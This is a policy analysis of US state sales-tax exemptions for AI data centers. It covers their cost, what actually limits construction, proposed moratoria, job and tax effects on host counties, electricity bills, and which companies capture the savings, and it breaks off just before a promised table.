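The $338 million is roughly what the sales tax alone would cost. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 100-megawatt site needs about $2.4 billion of servers and network equipment, so a 6 percent tax would cost $144 million at the start. The company would pay again after four years and after eight. The three payments have a present value of about $350 million, before any income tax deduction.

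The largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked in March 2026 was about ten times the size of the model's site. Most costs rise in proportion to capacity, so for a gigawatt site in the same model, the state tax breaks would be worth about $3.4 billion and a three-month delay would cost about $1.8 billion. The totals also depend heavily on future chip rents and on the site's assumed value after twelve years, so the ranking of the losses is more reliable than any single figure.

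### What limits the pace of building

Most operators want to connect to the grid, which can't take on new demand quickly. The median wait for new US power plants above 20 megawatts was 30 months for permission to connect in 2024, and another 35 months to start operating. Buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, wait more than two years on average in North America and sometimes five, up from about a year before the pandemic.

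Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared 20 US AI data centers in Epoch AI's database. Sites that relied mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months from project start to first operation, while those that relied on the grid took 25. The model uses 18 and 30 months for future projects because the queues are getting longer.

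Generating power on site has limits too. Large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. Fuel cells arrive in three to four months but cost much more. On-site power also becomes harder to run reliably at the gigawatt scale that the largest training sites need.

Waits vary widely, and some projects have moved quickly. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months, partly because the state handled construction and air quality permits at the same time. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

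Getting permits seems to delay data centers less than getting power. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers usually seek permits at several sites at once, often through specialists who then sell the approved land. Developers of training sites can also build wherever power is available soonest. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes them moving to states such as Louisiana and Mississippi for this reason.

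A site with power still needs chips. AI chips require fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Only a few companies can supply either in large amounts, and new factories take years to build. Computing capacity was scarce enough in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

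### Why a tax reduces profits more than construction

A tax on servers stops a project only if the project was barely worth building. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. Suppose, for illustration, that companies build the most valuable projects first, so the first gigawatt is worth $15.5 billion a year and each further gigawatt is worth $0.5 billion less. The fifteenth gigawatt then just covers its cost. Losing the sales tax exemption would raise that cost by about 4 percent, to $8.85 billion, and the fifteenth gigawatt would no longer be worth building.

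| Gigawatts that suppliers can power and equip | Built with the exemption | Built without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 14 |

When suppliers can support only 10 gigawatts, the last gigawatt built is worth $11 billion a year. It is well worth building even with the tax, which reduces profits by about $350 million a year per gigawatt. When suppliers can support 20 gigawatts, cost determines how much companies build, so the tax reduces the total.

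The Carnegie model suggests that a typical US project could easily absorb the tax. Losing the state tax breaks would lower the site's value by 3.4 percent. A 5 percent drop in revenue would lower it by about 8.5 percent, so losing the tax breaks is like losing 2 percent of revenue, or like chip rents falling from $10 to $9.80 an hour. If the value kept falling at the same rate, revenue would have to drop by almost 60 percent to make the site worthless. These figures describe a typical project in a state that welcomes data centers, and the weakest projects could absorb less.

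The supply of power isn't completely fixed, because a company can pay more to get it sooner. A tax could therefore stop the projects that use the most expensive power. But doubling the price of electricity and losing the state tax breaks would together cost about $780 million, or 8 percent of the site's value. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now," and that customers would pay for computing whatever its power cost.

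The shortage of power may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because companies file duplicate and speculative requests for grid connections. Industry insiders report that two-thirds of data center power requests disappear when utilities ask developers to pay. Charging for a place in the queue can therefore speed up serious projects. A sales tax doesn't have this effect, because a company owes it only when the servers arrive, usually near the end of construction.

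### When the tax could slow construction

Supply could loosen if utilities and equipment makers caught up, or if demand for AI grew more slowly than companies expect. Utilities could free up capacity without building new plants. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if the centers cut their grid use 1 percent of the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. Falling chip rents would be an early sign that supply had caught up. Companies would then start dropping their least profitable projects, and a 4 to 5 percent cost increase would stop some of them.

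A shortage of cash could have the same effect sooner. Epoch AI projected that five hyperscalers would soon spend more than their operations bring in, because their capital spending grew about 70 percent a year from mid-2023 to early 2026 while their cash from operations grew only 23 percent. On those trends, Oracle's capital spending had already passed its cash from operations by June 2026, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's in the third quarter of 2028.

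The five companies' combined spending was projected to exceed their operating cash in the third quarter of 2026, though starting the trends from a different point moves that date by up to a quarter in either direction. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment commentary site, reports that this began in the second quarter. All five companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of servers over several years, even though the companies pay for them at once.

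The companies have responded by borrowing, selling shares and leasing, according to FactSet (2026), and have not cut back. Wall Street's forecast for their AI spending in 2026 rose by half, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reported, even though Amazon's cash left over after investment had fallen to $1.2 billion over the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier. A 4 percent increase in cost looks small next to that rise in planned spending.

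Companies that could not raise more money would be delayed by the roughly two weeks estimated earlier. The delay could be longer if the tax made lenders refuse a project altogether. Comparing the tax with a rise in interest rates gives a sense of that risk. If a company pays 7 percent a year to finance servers that last five years, a 6 percent sales tax costs it as much as a rise in that rate to about 9.2 percent.

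Anthropic's backers have accepted differences of that size. Hutcheson describes $34.5 billion of debt that investors committed in 2026 to buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it, the largest part of which pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such promise, would be repaid last, and pays 8.5 percent. Hutcheson found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, which was announced when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

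An article in The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck in building AI data centers. It cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who puts the cost of a gigawatt as high as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that implies close to $7 trillion of investment by 2030. The article reports on a panel of executives whose computing companies depend on outside money and may well be short of it. A sales tax would hurt such companies more than it would hurt Microsoft. Larger companies might then take over some of their sites and chips, in which case the tax would affect who builds data centers more than how much gets built.

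### One state, all states or all countries

If one state repeals its tax breaks while others keep theirs, the repeal can delay a project only by driving it to a slower site. Suppose a company's first choice is a 100-megawatt site in State A, and its second choice is in State B. Both states offer typical tax breaks, and then State A repeals its own.

| Extra time before the site in B opens | Cost of that delay | Company's choice after A repeals | Delay caused by the repeal |
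|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Moves to B | None |
| 3 months | $178 million | Moves to B | 3 months |
| 6 months | $353 million | Stays in A and pays the tax | None |
| 12 months | $543 million | Stays in A and pays the tax | None |

The company moves only if the other site opens within about six months of the first, so repeal can't delay its data center by more than about six months. The effect on the country's total capacity is smaller still, because if the company gives up a site in A that already has power, another company that needs computing can take the site and pay the tax.

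If A and B both repeal their tax breaks, the company stays in A in every case and opens on time. Joint repeal can even lead to an earlier opening. Suppose only B offers tax breaks, and its site would open three months later than A's. The company chooses B because the tax breaks are worth more to it than three months. Once B also repeals, the company chooses A and opens three months sooner.

Foreign tax breaks can draw projects to places where building takes longer in the same way. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, India's tax holiday could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, almost enough to make up for a year's delay. Under optimistic assumptions about the rules, the holiday would move India ahead of the United States in the model's ranking.

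If all US states repealed their tax breaks together, some projects might go abroad. Repeal would lower the value of a US site by 3.4 percent. In the model, a one-year delay lowers it by about 5.5 percent and drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. Repeal would lower it by less, so the United States would rank somewhere between second and fifth.

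The Gulf countries couldn't take many of the projects. They generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in total in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, and their data centers compete with American ones for turbines and chips. The United States also controls exports of the most advanced chips. A company that gives up a US site with power for a foreign site without it loses more from the delay than it saves in tax.

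If every country withdrew its tax breaks, no company could avoid the higher cost by moving. Timing would then change only if companies built less in total. The delay would be two to three weeks of growth if cost limits building, and zero if power or chips do.

### Bans on construction

A construction moratorium forbids building outright, so unlike a pause on tax breaks, it reduces capacity even when companies are willing to pay more.

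The strictest proposal in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very power-dense or liquid-cooled servers. It would halt all construction and upgrades at these sites, including projects already underway, until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, a share of AI's gains for workers, and no government subsidies for data centers.

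The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on new buildings. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center, so it might stop owners from replacing old chips with new ones. It would also forbid exporting chips to AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so companies could not easily move their plans abroad.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the idea still had little support in Congress a week later. In November, after Democrats won control of both chambers, a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill's passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge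 a national moratorium* (2026). One was Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that sets the terms of House debates. Even if the bill passes, a veto is likely because President Trump's administration promotes data center construction.

New York has gone further than any other state in restricting data centers. Its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits in June 2026, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that bars the largest data centers for up to a year, which *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (ABC11, 2026) calls the country's first statewide moratorium. The legislature's bill is stricter, and Hochul had not decided by early September whether to sign it, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes,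 2026). She often leaves controversial bills until December.

New York's moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of what analysts expect the largest companies to spend on AI in 2026. Maine's governor vetoed a construction moratorium, but the state repealed its tax breaks. By March 2026, 12 states were considering moratoria and more than 100 communities had passed them, according to the newsletter Wyde.

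Like a repeal in one state, local bans mostly move projects elsewhere, but they can cause longer delays. If the next available site would open a year later, a company can stay and pay a tax, but a ban forces it to take the slower site. The effect on the national total depends on where the bans are. A ban in a town with no spare electricity has little effect, while a ban in a place with a large grid connection removes a site that companies can't easily replace.

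A national moratorium that stopped all growth in US computing capacity for a year would set that capacity back by about a year, compared with two to three weeks for losing the tax breaks. Frontier training might slow by less at first, because the leading developers could outbid other users for chips. Companies could also build unusually fast after the ban if chips and power equipment had piled up during it.

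### Would repeal slow AI, or help China?

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to slow AI down so that democratic institutions have time to catch up, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. The bill's findings also quote AI company leaders who favor a slowdown on certain conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in 2026 that they would support one if other countries joined.

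Repealing the tax breaks would cause very little delay. The formula used earlier to convert a price increase into weeks of growth can also be reversed to find the tax needed for a longer delay. The table keeps the earlier assumptions of fixed budgets, 2.5-fold yearly growth, and equipment at 68 percent of a site's yearly cost.

| Delay wanted | Necessary rise in the cost of computing | Necessary sales tax on equipment |
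|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 12% |
| 3 months | 26% | 38% |
| 6 months | 58% | 85% |
| 1 year | 150% | 220% |

Ordinary state sales taxes are far below these rates. If power or chips limit construction, the necessary tax would be even higher, because the first part of it would only reduce profits. A single state that imposed such a tax would lose nearly all its projects.

Slower grid connections would delay AI more than repealing the tax breaks would, and faster ones could easily cancel the effect of repeal. A 100-megawatt site would be about $15 million better off in a state that ended its tax breaks but supplied power six months sooner. People who want AI to slow down therefore have more reason to watch state decisions on permits and power than on sales tax, though they can still support repeal for the money it raises.

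Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose a moratorium because they think it would give up the benefits of AI and leave the field to authoritarian governments. Their argument doesn't extend to tax breaks, which they would consider keeping mainly in exchange for something, such as clean energy.

In 2025 about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14 percent were in China, a ratio of about 5.4 to 1. If losing the tax breaks reduced US capacity by 4 percent and China's didn't change, the ratio would fall to about 5.1 to 1.

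Even that change matters less because China is short of chips, and a US sales tax wouldn't help it make more. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026. Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

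A long moratorium is a more serious concern. If US capacity stopped growing and China's grew 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in just under two years. If China's grew by half each year, which may be more realistic given its shortage of chips, catching up would take about four. The bill's export ban would slow China further by cutting off the American chips it can still buy. A one-year pause would therefore narrow the US lead without ending it, but the bill sets no end date.

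## What do host communities gain?

A county that gets a data center usually gains a modest number of permanent jobs and, if its tax rates are high enough, a lot of property tax revenue. Economists disagree about how many jobs it gains. Estimates published in 2026 range from a gain of 100–200 jobs in a typical county to a rise of several percent in total employment, which would mean thousands of jobs. Residents may also pay more for electricity and housing, and the state usually bears most of the cost of the sales tax exemption.

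Few people work in the data centers themselves. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one for every 650 square feet. About half of the data center workers are contractors, such as electricians and security guards, and the average pay is about $100,000 a year. A county can gain thousands of jobs only if data centers also attract other companies or support a lot of local spending.

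### How economists have measured the job gains

As with factories, the difficulty is that data centers tend to go to counties that were already growing.

Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found that each new data center in Texas added about 195 jobs in nonresidential building construction. He found no statistically clear gain in the information sector, which includes data centers. The study used employment records for 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 and the state's list of data centers that receive its tax exemption. It compared the change in employment in counties that got a data center with the change in counties that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences.

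The method works only if both groups of counties were growing at the same rate beforehand. Their growth rates differed for total employment and construction as a whole, so Hicks also tracked employment for two years before and after each opening, and again found no net gain. Hicks concludes that job creation can't justify the tax breaks. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain. For data processing, the central estimate was 153 jobs per data center.

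Some of the new data processing jobs may be existing jobs that were reclassified. Since 2010, US employment has grown by 256,000 in data processing and fallen by 294,000 in wired telecommunications, and Hicks suspects that many of the same people moved between the two categories.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, applied a similar method to the whole country, comparing counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term. In metropolitan counties it rose by 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent, while the gains in less populated counties were negligible. Rural areas have fewer contractors and suppliers, so data centers bring in many services from outside. Unemployment did fall slightly in rural counties, according to Georgia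 Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*

Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, a sample that excludes older clusters such as Northern Virginia. They compared each county with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of counties without large data centers that had followed the same employment trend. Six years after the opening, private employment was 4.2 percent higher than in the synthetic control. For the median county, that meant about 4,400 extra jobs, including 700 in construction and 500 in the information sector.

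Bahar and Wright have since replaced these results. Their updated summary, Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, covers about 1,500 data centers and compares places that got one with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is better in principle because a company had judged both kinds of place suitable, but it relies on only 52 canceled projects. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, whereas the earlier paper had found a gain of about 3 percent.

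Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, studied changes in about 3,100 counties between 1995 and 2020. They predicted each county's data center growth from its distance to the nearest hub of the long-distance fiber network and its 1980 share of the country's college-educated urban population. They multiplied these by the growth of data center revenue abroad:

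predicted growth = a × (closeness to fiber × growth in China) + b × (1980 college share × growth in other foreign countries)

When a county's cumulative data center revenue grew about 2.7-fold, its employment was 3.9 percent higher by 2020 and its data processing employment was 29 percent higher. These estimates come from a shift-share design, which predicts a county's growth in data centers using data center growth in China. Events in one US county can't cause data centers to grow there, so the prediction leaves out growth that the county attracted through its own recent success.

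When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain in construction disappeared, but the gains in data processing jobs, incomes and the number of businesses remained.

The prediction may also pick out large, educated cities that would have grown without data centers. In a version based only on whether a county ever had a data center, employment rises by nearly a fifth, too much to attribute to a few buildings. In a later revision, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the two local conditions with access points to the fiber network and terrain suited to long-distance cables. They still found gains in total employment and the number of businesses.

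| Study | Comparison | Effect on jobs | What held up in the authors' checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Texas counties without data centers | No clear net gain | 195 jobs in nonresidential building |
| Yue and Zeng | Similar US counties without data centers | 3.5% rise | Gains in metropolitan counties, not rural ones |
| Bahar and Wright, earlier paper | Weighted mix of counties without large data centers | 4.2% rise | The average gain, but not in a test with made-up opening dates |
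| Brookings, updated results | Places with canceled projects | 100 to 200 jobs in two industries | Replaces the earlier paper |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties with less predicted growth | 3.9% rise | Data processing jobs and number of businesses |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap arises because the studies count different jobs. The 100 to 200 jobs are in data processing and telecommunications, while the 4,400 are in all private businesses. The closest match in the earlier paper is its estimate of 500 jobs in the information sector, a broader category. Bahar and Wright's estimate fell by 60 to 80 percent when measured against the 500 jobs, compared with more than 95 percent when measured against the 4,400.

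The estimated gain in total employment depends most on the comparison group. In the earlier paper, a standard regression without synthetic controls gave a gain of 14.6 percent. Matching each county to others with the same trend cut that to 4.2 percent, so about 10 points of the first estimate probably arose because host counties were already growing faster. Some of the remaining gain may have the same cause.

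Bahar and Wright also assigned made-up opening dates to 300 counties without data centers. Six years after those dates, about 63 percent of these counties differed from their synthetic controls, in either direction, by at least as much as the counties with data centers did on average. A 4 percent difference is therefore common even without a data center. The test doesn't rule out a real gain, because single counties vary much more than an average of 90 counties.

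The 4,400 jobs are also hard to reconcile with the number of people who work in data centers. The median county in the study had two large data centers. At 125 workers each, the middle of Bahar and Wright's assumed range, they would employ 250 people, leaving about 17 other jobs for each on-site worker. Research that Bahar and Wright cite finds about 1.6 extra local jobs for each new manufacturing job and 2.5 for each high-tech job. Counties with several large data centers also gained less (2.5 percent) than counties with one (5.8 percent), though they should have gained more if data centers were causing the growth.

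Differences in timing account for a few percentage points. In the earlier paper, counties that got their first data center between 2015 and 2019 gained 6.4 percent, while counties that got theirs between 2008 and 2014 gained 2.9 percent. Hicks's two-year window could miss gains that build slowly, like those Yue and Zeng found. None of the studies offers much evidence about the largest AI sites, because their data end in 2020 or 2024.

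The type of data center seems to matter, but the pattern isn't stable. The updated results show telecommunications jobs growing only around hyperscale sites. An earlier note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), found them growing by 46 percent around hyperscale sites and 36 percent around colocation sites.

Data centers don't appear to take many jobs from neighboring counties, so spillovers between counties explain little of the gap. Employment rose by 1.7 percent across whole commuting zones, the groups of counties within which most people live and work. The average zone in the study had more than twice as many private jobs as the average host county, so 1.7 percent is about 13,000 jobs. That is close to the 14,000 jobs that a 4.2 percent rise would mean in the average host county.

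Bahar and Wright's earlier paper found larger gains in the half of its counties with fewer jobs, 5.6 percent compared with 3.3 percent. This also seems to contradict Yue and Zeng on rural areas, but many of the counties with fewer jobs may still belong to metropolitan areas.

Bahar and Wright have since studied satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Wright said that a new data center appears as "a localized dot" and its light doesn't spread. This fits the updated results better than the earlier ones. The most defensible estimate for a typical county is one or two hundred permanent jobs, plus construction work. Metropolitan areas may gain more, but no study has established this.

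### Property tax

Property tax revenue is a more dependable gain than jobs, but the amount varies widely. In fiscal 2023, data centers provided 31 percent of Loudoun County's local tax revenue and 7 percent of neighboring Prince William County's. In at least one other Virginia locality with an established data center market, the share was below 1 percent.

Loudoun County now says that data centers generate nearly half of its property tax revenue, according to Straight Arrow. The money has helped the county cut residential real estate taxes by 38 percent since 2010, which Hicks estimates saves the owner of a median-priced home more than $3,000 a year. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, taxes from a Meta project paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000. Loudoun has the largest cluster of data centers in the world, so few other counties can expect similar results.

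Local officials in Virginia told JLARC that data centers are attractive because they have few workers who use the roads or send children to local schools, and so cost little to serve.

Much of the revenue depends on how a county taxes computer equipment. JLARC calculated what Virginia localities would collect over five years from a data center with $150 million of equipment. The amounts ranged from $0.4 million to $10.8 million, because some localities had cut their rates sharply to attract the industry.

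Georgia's counties collect most of the tax on data centers. Local governments collect $27.8 million a year from the typical complex near Atlanta that Justice and Shepherd described, and waive $5.9 million.

### The state pays and the county collects

Virginia's data centers saved $928.6 million in sales tax in fiscal 2023, of which $683 million would have gone to the state. The state's sales tax rate is 4.3 percent, the locality's is 1 percent, and the region's is between 0.7 and 1.7 percent. Property tax goes entirely to the locality.

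The break-even formula used earlier for states gives a very different result for a county's exemption when only local taxes count. The example here scales JLARC's five-year property tax figures up to $1 billion of servers.

| | County with the highest equipment tax | County with the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| State sales tax forgone | $43 million | $43 million |
| Local sales tax forgone | $10 million | $10 million |
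| Property tax on the servers over five years | $72 million | $2.7 million |
| Break-even share for the county | 12% | 79% |

The high-tax county comes out ahead even if seven out of eight data centers would have come anyway. The low-tax county probably loses money on the servers, though it also collects tax on the land and buildings. Neither county has to consider the $43 million that the state gives up.

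In Georgia, the exemption cost the state about $290 million in 2025, after allowing for the data centers it attracted. To match that loss, local governments would need the property tax from about ten typical complexes that came because of the exemption. Even then, the money would go to the counties that host them, while taxpayers across the state would bear the loss.

### Electricity bills

A new data center can lower other customers' electricity bills by spreading the cost of the utility's existing plants and lines over more sales, but it can raise them if the utility has to build more or buy scarcer power. Past evidence is mixed, partly because the grid used to have more spare capacity.

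*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that doubling the data center capacity that states have added since 2015 lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5 percent, holding household demand constant. Yue and Zeng found that prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened. But they could measure this only where a utility served a small enough area, and they consider it less certain than their other results.

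Alvarez and colleagues also found higher electricity prices. They report the effect as 0.9 percent, but it is probably 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Their summary statistics list the average price increase from 1995 to 2020 as 3.8 percent, but prices rose by about half, or nearly 4 cents. The effect vanished when they compared counties within the same state. That may mean data centers didn't raise prices, or that utilities spread the increase over so many counties that the comparison missed it.

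Future increases in electricity bills look more likely, because utilities now have to build for data centers. A study for Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found that the state's data centers were paying their full share of current costs, but estimated that a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, excluding inflation. Customers could also have to pay for plants and power lines if utilities build them for data centers that never open.

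*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges account for the rest. Building gas plants near the data centers would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. If data centers didn't share the cost of transmission, the increase would be 1.87 cents. Companies won't build every project they have announced, so the actual increase may be smaller.

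These costs fall on a much wider area than the tax revenue reaches. Power supply costs for PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year. Data centers caused nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to Brookings. That is about $8 billion, or roughly $120 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. A Loudoun homeowner who saves $3,000 in property tax can easily afford a higher power bill, but a household elsewhere in Dominion's territory could pay $170 to $440 more a year by 2040 with no property tax cut.

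### House prices and daily life

Home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent in places that got a large data center, according to updated Brookings results. Alvarez and colleagues found a larger effect that held when they compared counties in the same state. Homeowners gain from higher prices, but renters and first-time buyers lose, especially if wages don't rise too.

A county average can hide losses close to the site. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, and some neighbors say the constant low hum affects their well-being. The hum is rarely loud enough to break a noise ordinance, and most data centers draw no complaints. Most also use no more water than a large office building, though a few use much more. Alvarez and colleagues found in their revised paper that public water withdrawals rose in counties where data centers grew.

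### What a permanent job costs

Justice and Shepherd credit Georgia's exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs running data centers in 2025, based on their estimate that it attracted 30 percent of the industry. The state auditor's summary puts the cost at $42,646 per job, calculated as the forgone state tax, less the new state revenue, divided by the total number of construction and operating jobs. The cost per job is much higher if only the permanent jobs are counted.

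| Cost to the state in 2025 | Jobs counted | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| $433 million (all forgone tax, less new revenue) | Construction and operations | About $43,000 |
| $433 million | Operations only | About $264,000 |
| $290 million (tax lost on data centers that would have come anyway, less new revenue) | Operations only | About $177,000 |

The last row gives the best estimate, because Georgia couldn't have taxed data centers that wouldn't have come without the exemption. The 1,641 jobs paid about $90,000 each that year, so the state gave up nearly twice that much per job. If the exemption attracted more than 30 percent of the data centers, the cost per job would be lower.

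Cost per job is a one-year figure, and it is too high during a building boom, when companies are buying servers for sites that haven't hired their staff yet. It also leaves out construction jobs and the property tax that counties collect. Other omissions make the exemption look cheaper than it is, including the sales tax that local governments forgo, higher electricity bills, and the jobs Georgia could have supported by spending the $290 million or cutting other taxes.

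Bahar and Wright's earlier paper was more favorable. It estimated a cost per job of tens of thousands of dollars, in line with typical incentives, but it assumed about 4,000 new jobs in the median county. If the number is 100 to 200, the cost per job is 20 to 40 times as high.

The finding that incentives equal 62 percent of investment in colocation counties, compared with 2 percent in hyperscale ones, also needs care. The calculation divides each state's total forgone revenue among its host counties and compares it with construction costs alone, although the exemption mainly covers servers. An exemption from a 6 or 7 percent sales tax can't be worth 62 percent of a company's total spending on a site.

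## Which companies keep the money?

A few large companies receive most of the tax breaks, but a company that saves tax on a server may have to share the savings with its suppliers or customers. While chips and power are scarce, cloud companies and chip makers probably keep most of the savings, and people who use AI get very little.

### Who receives the tax breaks

In Virginia, five companies received 82 percent of data centers' sales tax savings in fiscal 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, which cites JLARC. The savings totaled $928.6 million, so the five saved an average of about $152 million each. Roughly 25 other companies shared the remaining $167 million, and JLARC put the median saving at $5.4 million. State law forbids officials to publish figures that could identify a company, as the Virginia Department of Taxation notes, so the names of the five are not public.

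Records from other states do include names.

| State and period | Largest recipients | Their share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal 2023 | Five unnamed companies | 82% | Tax saved |
| Washington, 2018–2023 | Microsoft | More than 65% | Tax saved |
| Ohio, 2026 estimate | Amazon, Google and Meta | About 78% | Expected savings over up to 40 years |
| Illinois, agreements from 2020 to 2025 | CyrusOne, a landlord | About 9% | Investment pledged |

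Microsoft saved more than $300 million in Washington over those six years, including $68.4 million in 2023, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times. Microsoft told the reporters that it employed 417 people in its Washington data centers. The Washington State Department of Revenue's *Descriptive Statistics 2025 Report* (2025) lists total savings of $119.9 million for 30 companies in 2024.

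The Ohio figures come from a state document that Signal Ohio obtained. It lists about $600 million in tax savings each for affiliates of Google, Meta and Amazon, out of a total of $2.3 billion. The equal amounts are hard to believe, because an industry-backed study, also covered by Signal Ohio, puts Amazon's investment in the state at $23.8 billion, compared with $7.2 billion for Google and $4 billion for Meta. Amazon has therefore probably saved the most. The total is also far too low, since Ohio gave up $1.57 billion in 2025 alone.

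Illinois looks different because landlords such as Digital Realty and CyrusOne hold most of its agreements. Its estimates are also shaky. According to Szalinski (2026), in *Here are the Illinois data centers on track for more than $650M*, the state's estimated total fell from $983.2 million to $666.6 million in a year, mostly because of one site in DeKalb, and the earlier report may have contained an error.

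### How tenants claim the exemption

In Virginia, the landlord of a rented data center signs the agreement with the state, and its tenants can then buy their own servers tax-free. JLARC's company figures list the whole saving under the landlord. If any of the five largest recipients is a landlord, some of its recorded saving went to tenants. A cloud company that rents space may have saved more than these figures show.

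Illinois gives tenants their own certificates. By the end of 2025 it had issued 91 to tenants and 34 to owners and operators, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity. A landlord and its tenants can combine their spending to reach the $250 million minimum.

Washington also lets both owners and tenants claim the tax break, as long as the building as a whole meets the hiring requirement. Tenants in the Seattle area have claimed six certificates and owners four, according to the state auditors' *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026).

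In Texas, the owner, operator and occupant of a data center can each register. If the site misses its targets, all of them owe the tax they avoided, plus penalties and interest, according to an application form from the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts. The Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas* lists Anthropic as the occupant of two sites run by the computing company Fluidstack. Oracle is the occupant of eight buildings at the Abilene campus that serves OpenAI.

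The register doesn't list dollar amounts or who bought the servers. But Anthropic can claim an exemption directly on any equipment it buys for its two sites. OpenAI benefits from the exemption in Abilene only if Oracle charges it less as a result.

### Following one dollar

Economists use the word incidence for who ends up better off from a tax break, whoever formally receives it. In a competitive market, it depends on how easily each side can change what it buys or sells:

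buyer's share of the saving = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If sellers can't supply any more, s is zero and buyers bid the price up until the whole tax saving goes to sellers. If sellers can easily expand, the price stays close to their costs and buyers keep nearly all of the saving.

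Suppose a state waives $1 of tax on a server that a cloud company buys. If the cloud company has no good substitute for the chips in the server, the chip maker can take part of that dollar by raising its price. A single state's exemption gives the chip maker little reason to do this, because it sells the same chips everywhere. An exemption in nearly every state gives it more reason, because most American buyers can then pay more.

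Building contractors are easy to replace, so they keep little of the money. The few makers of large turbines and transformers have full order books and can charge more. Landowners compete with those in other states, but if several companies want the same site with power, they will bid up its price by as much as the exemption is worth to them.

The cloud company keeps whatever part of the tax break its suppliers don't take, unless competition forces it to charge AI developers less. A developer that gets a discount can keep it, spend it on more computing, or lower its own prices. The table shows how 100 cents of a tax break might be split in three invented cases.

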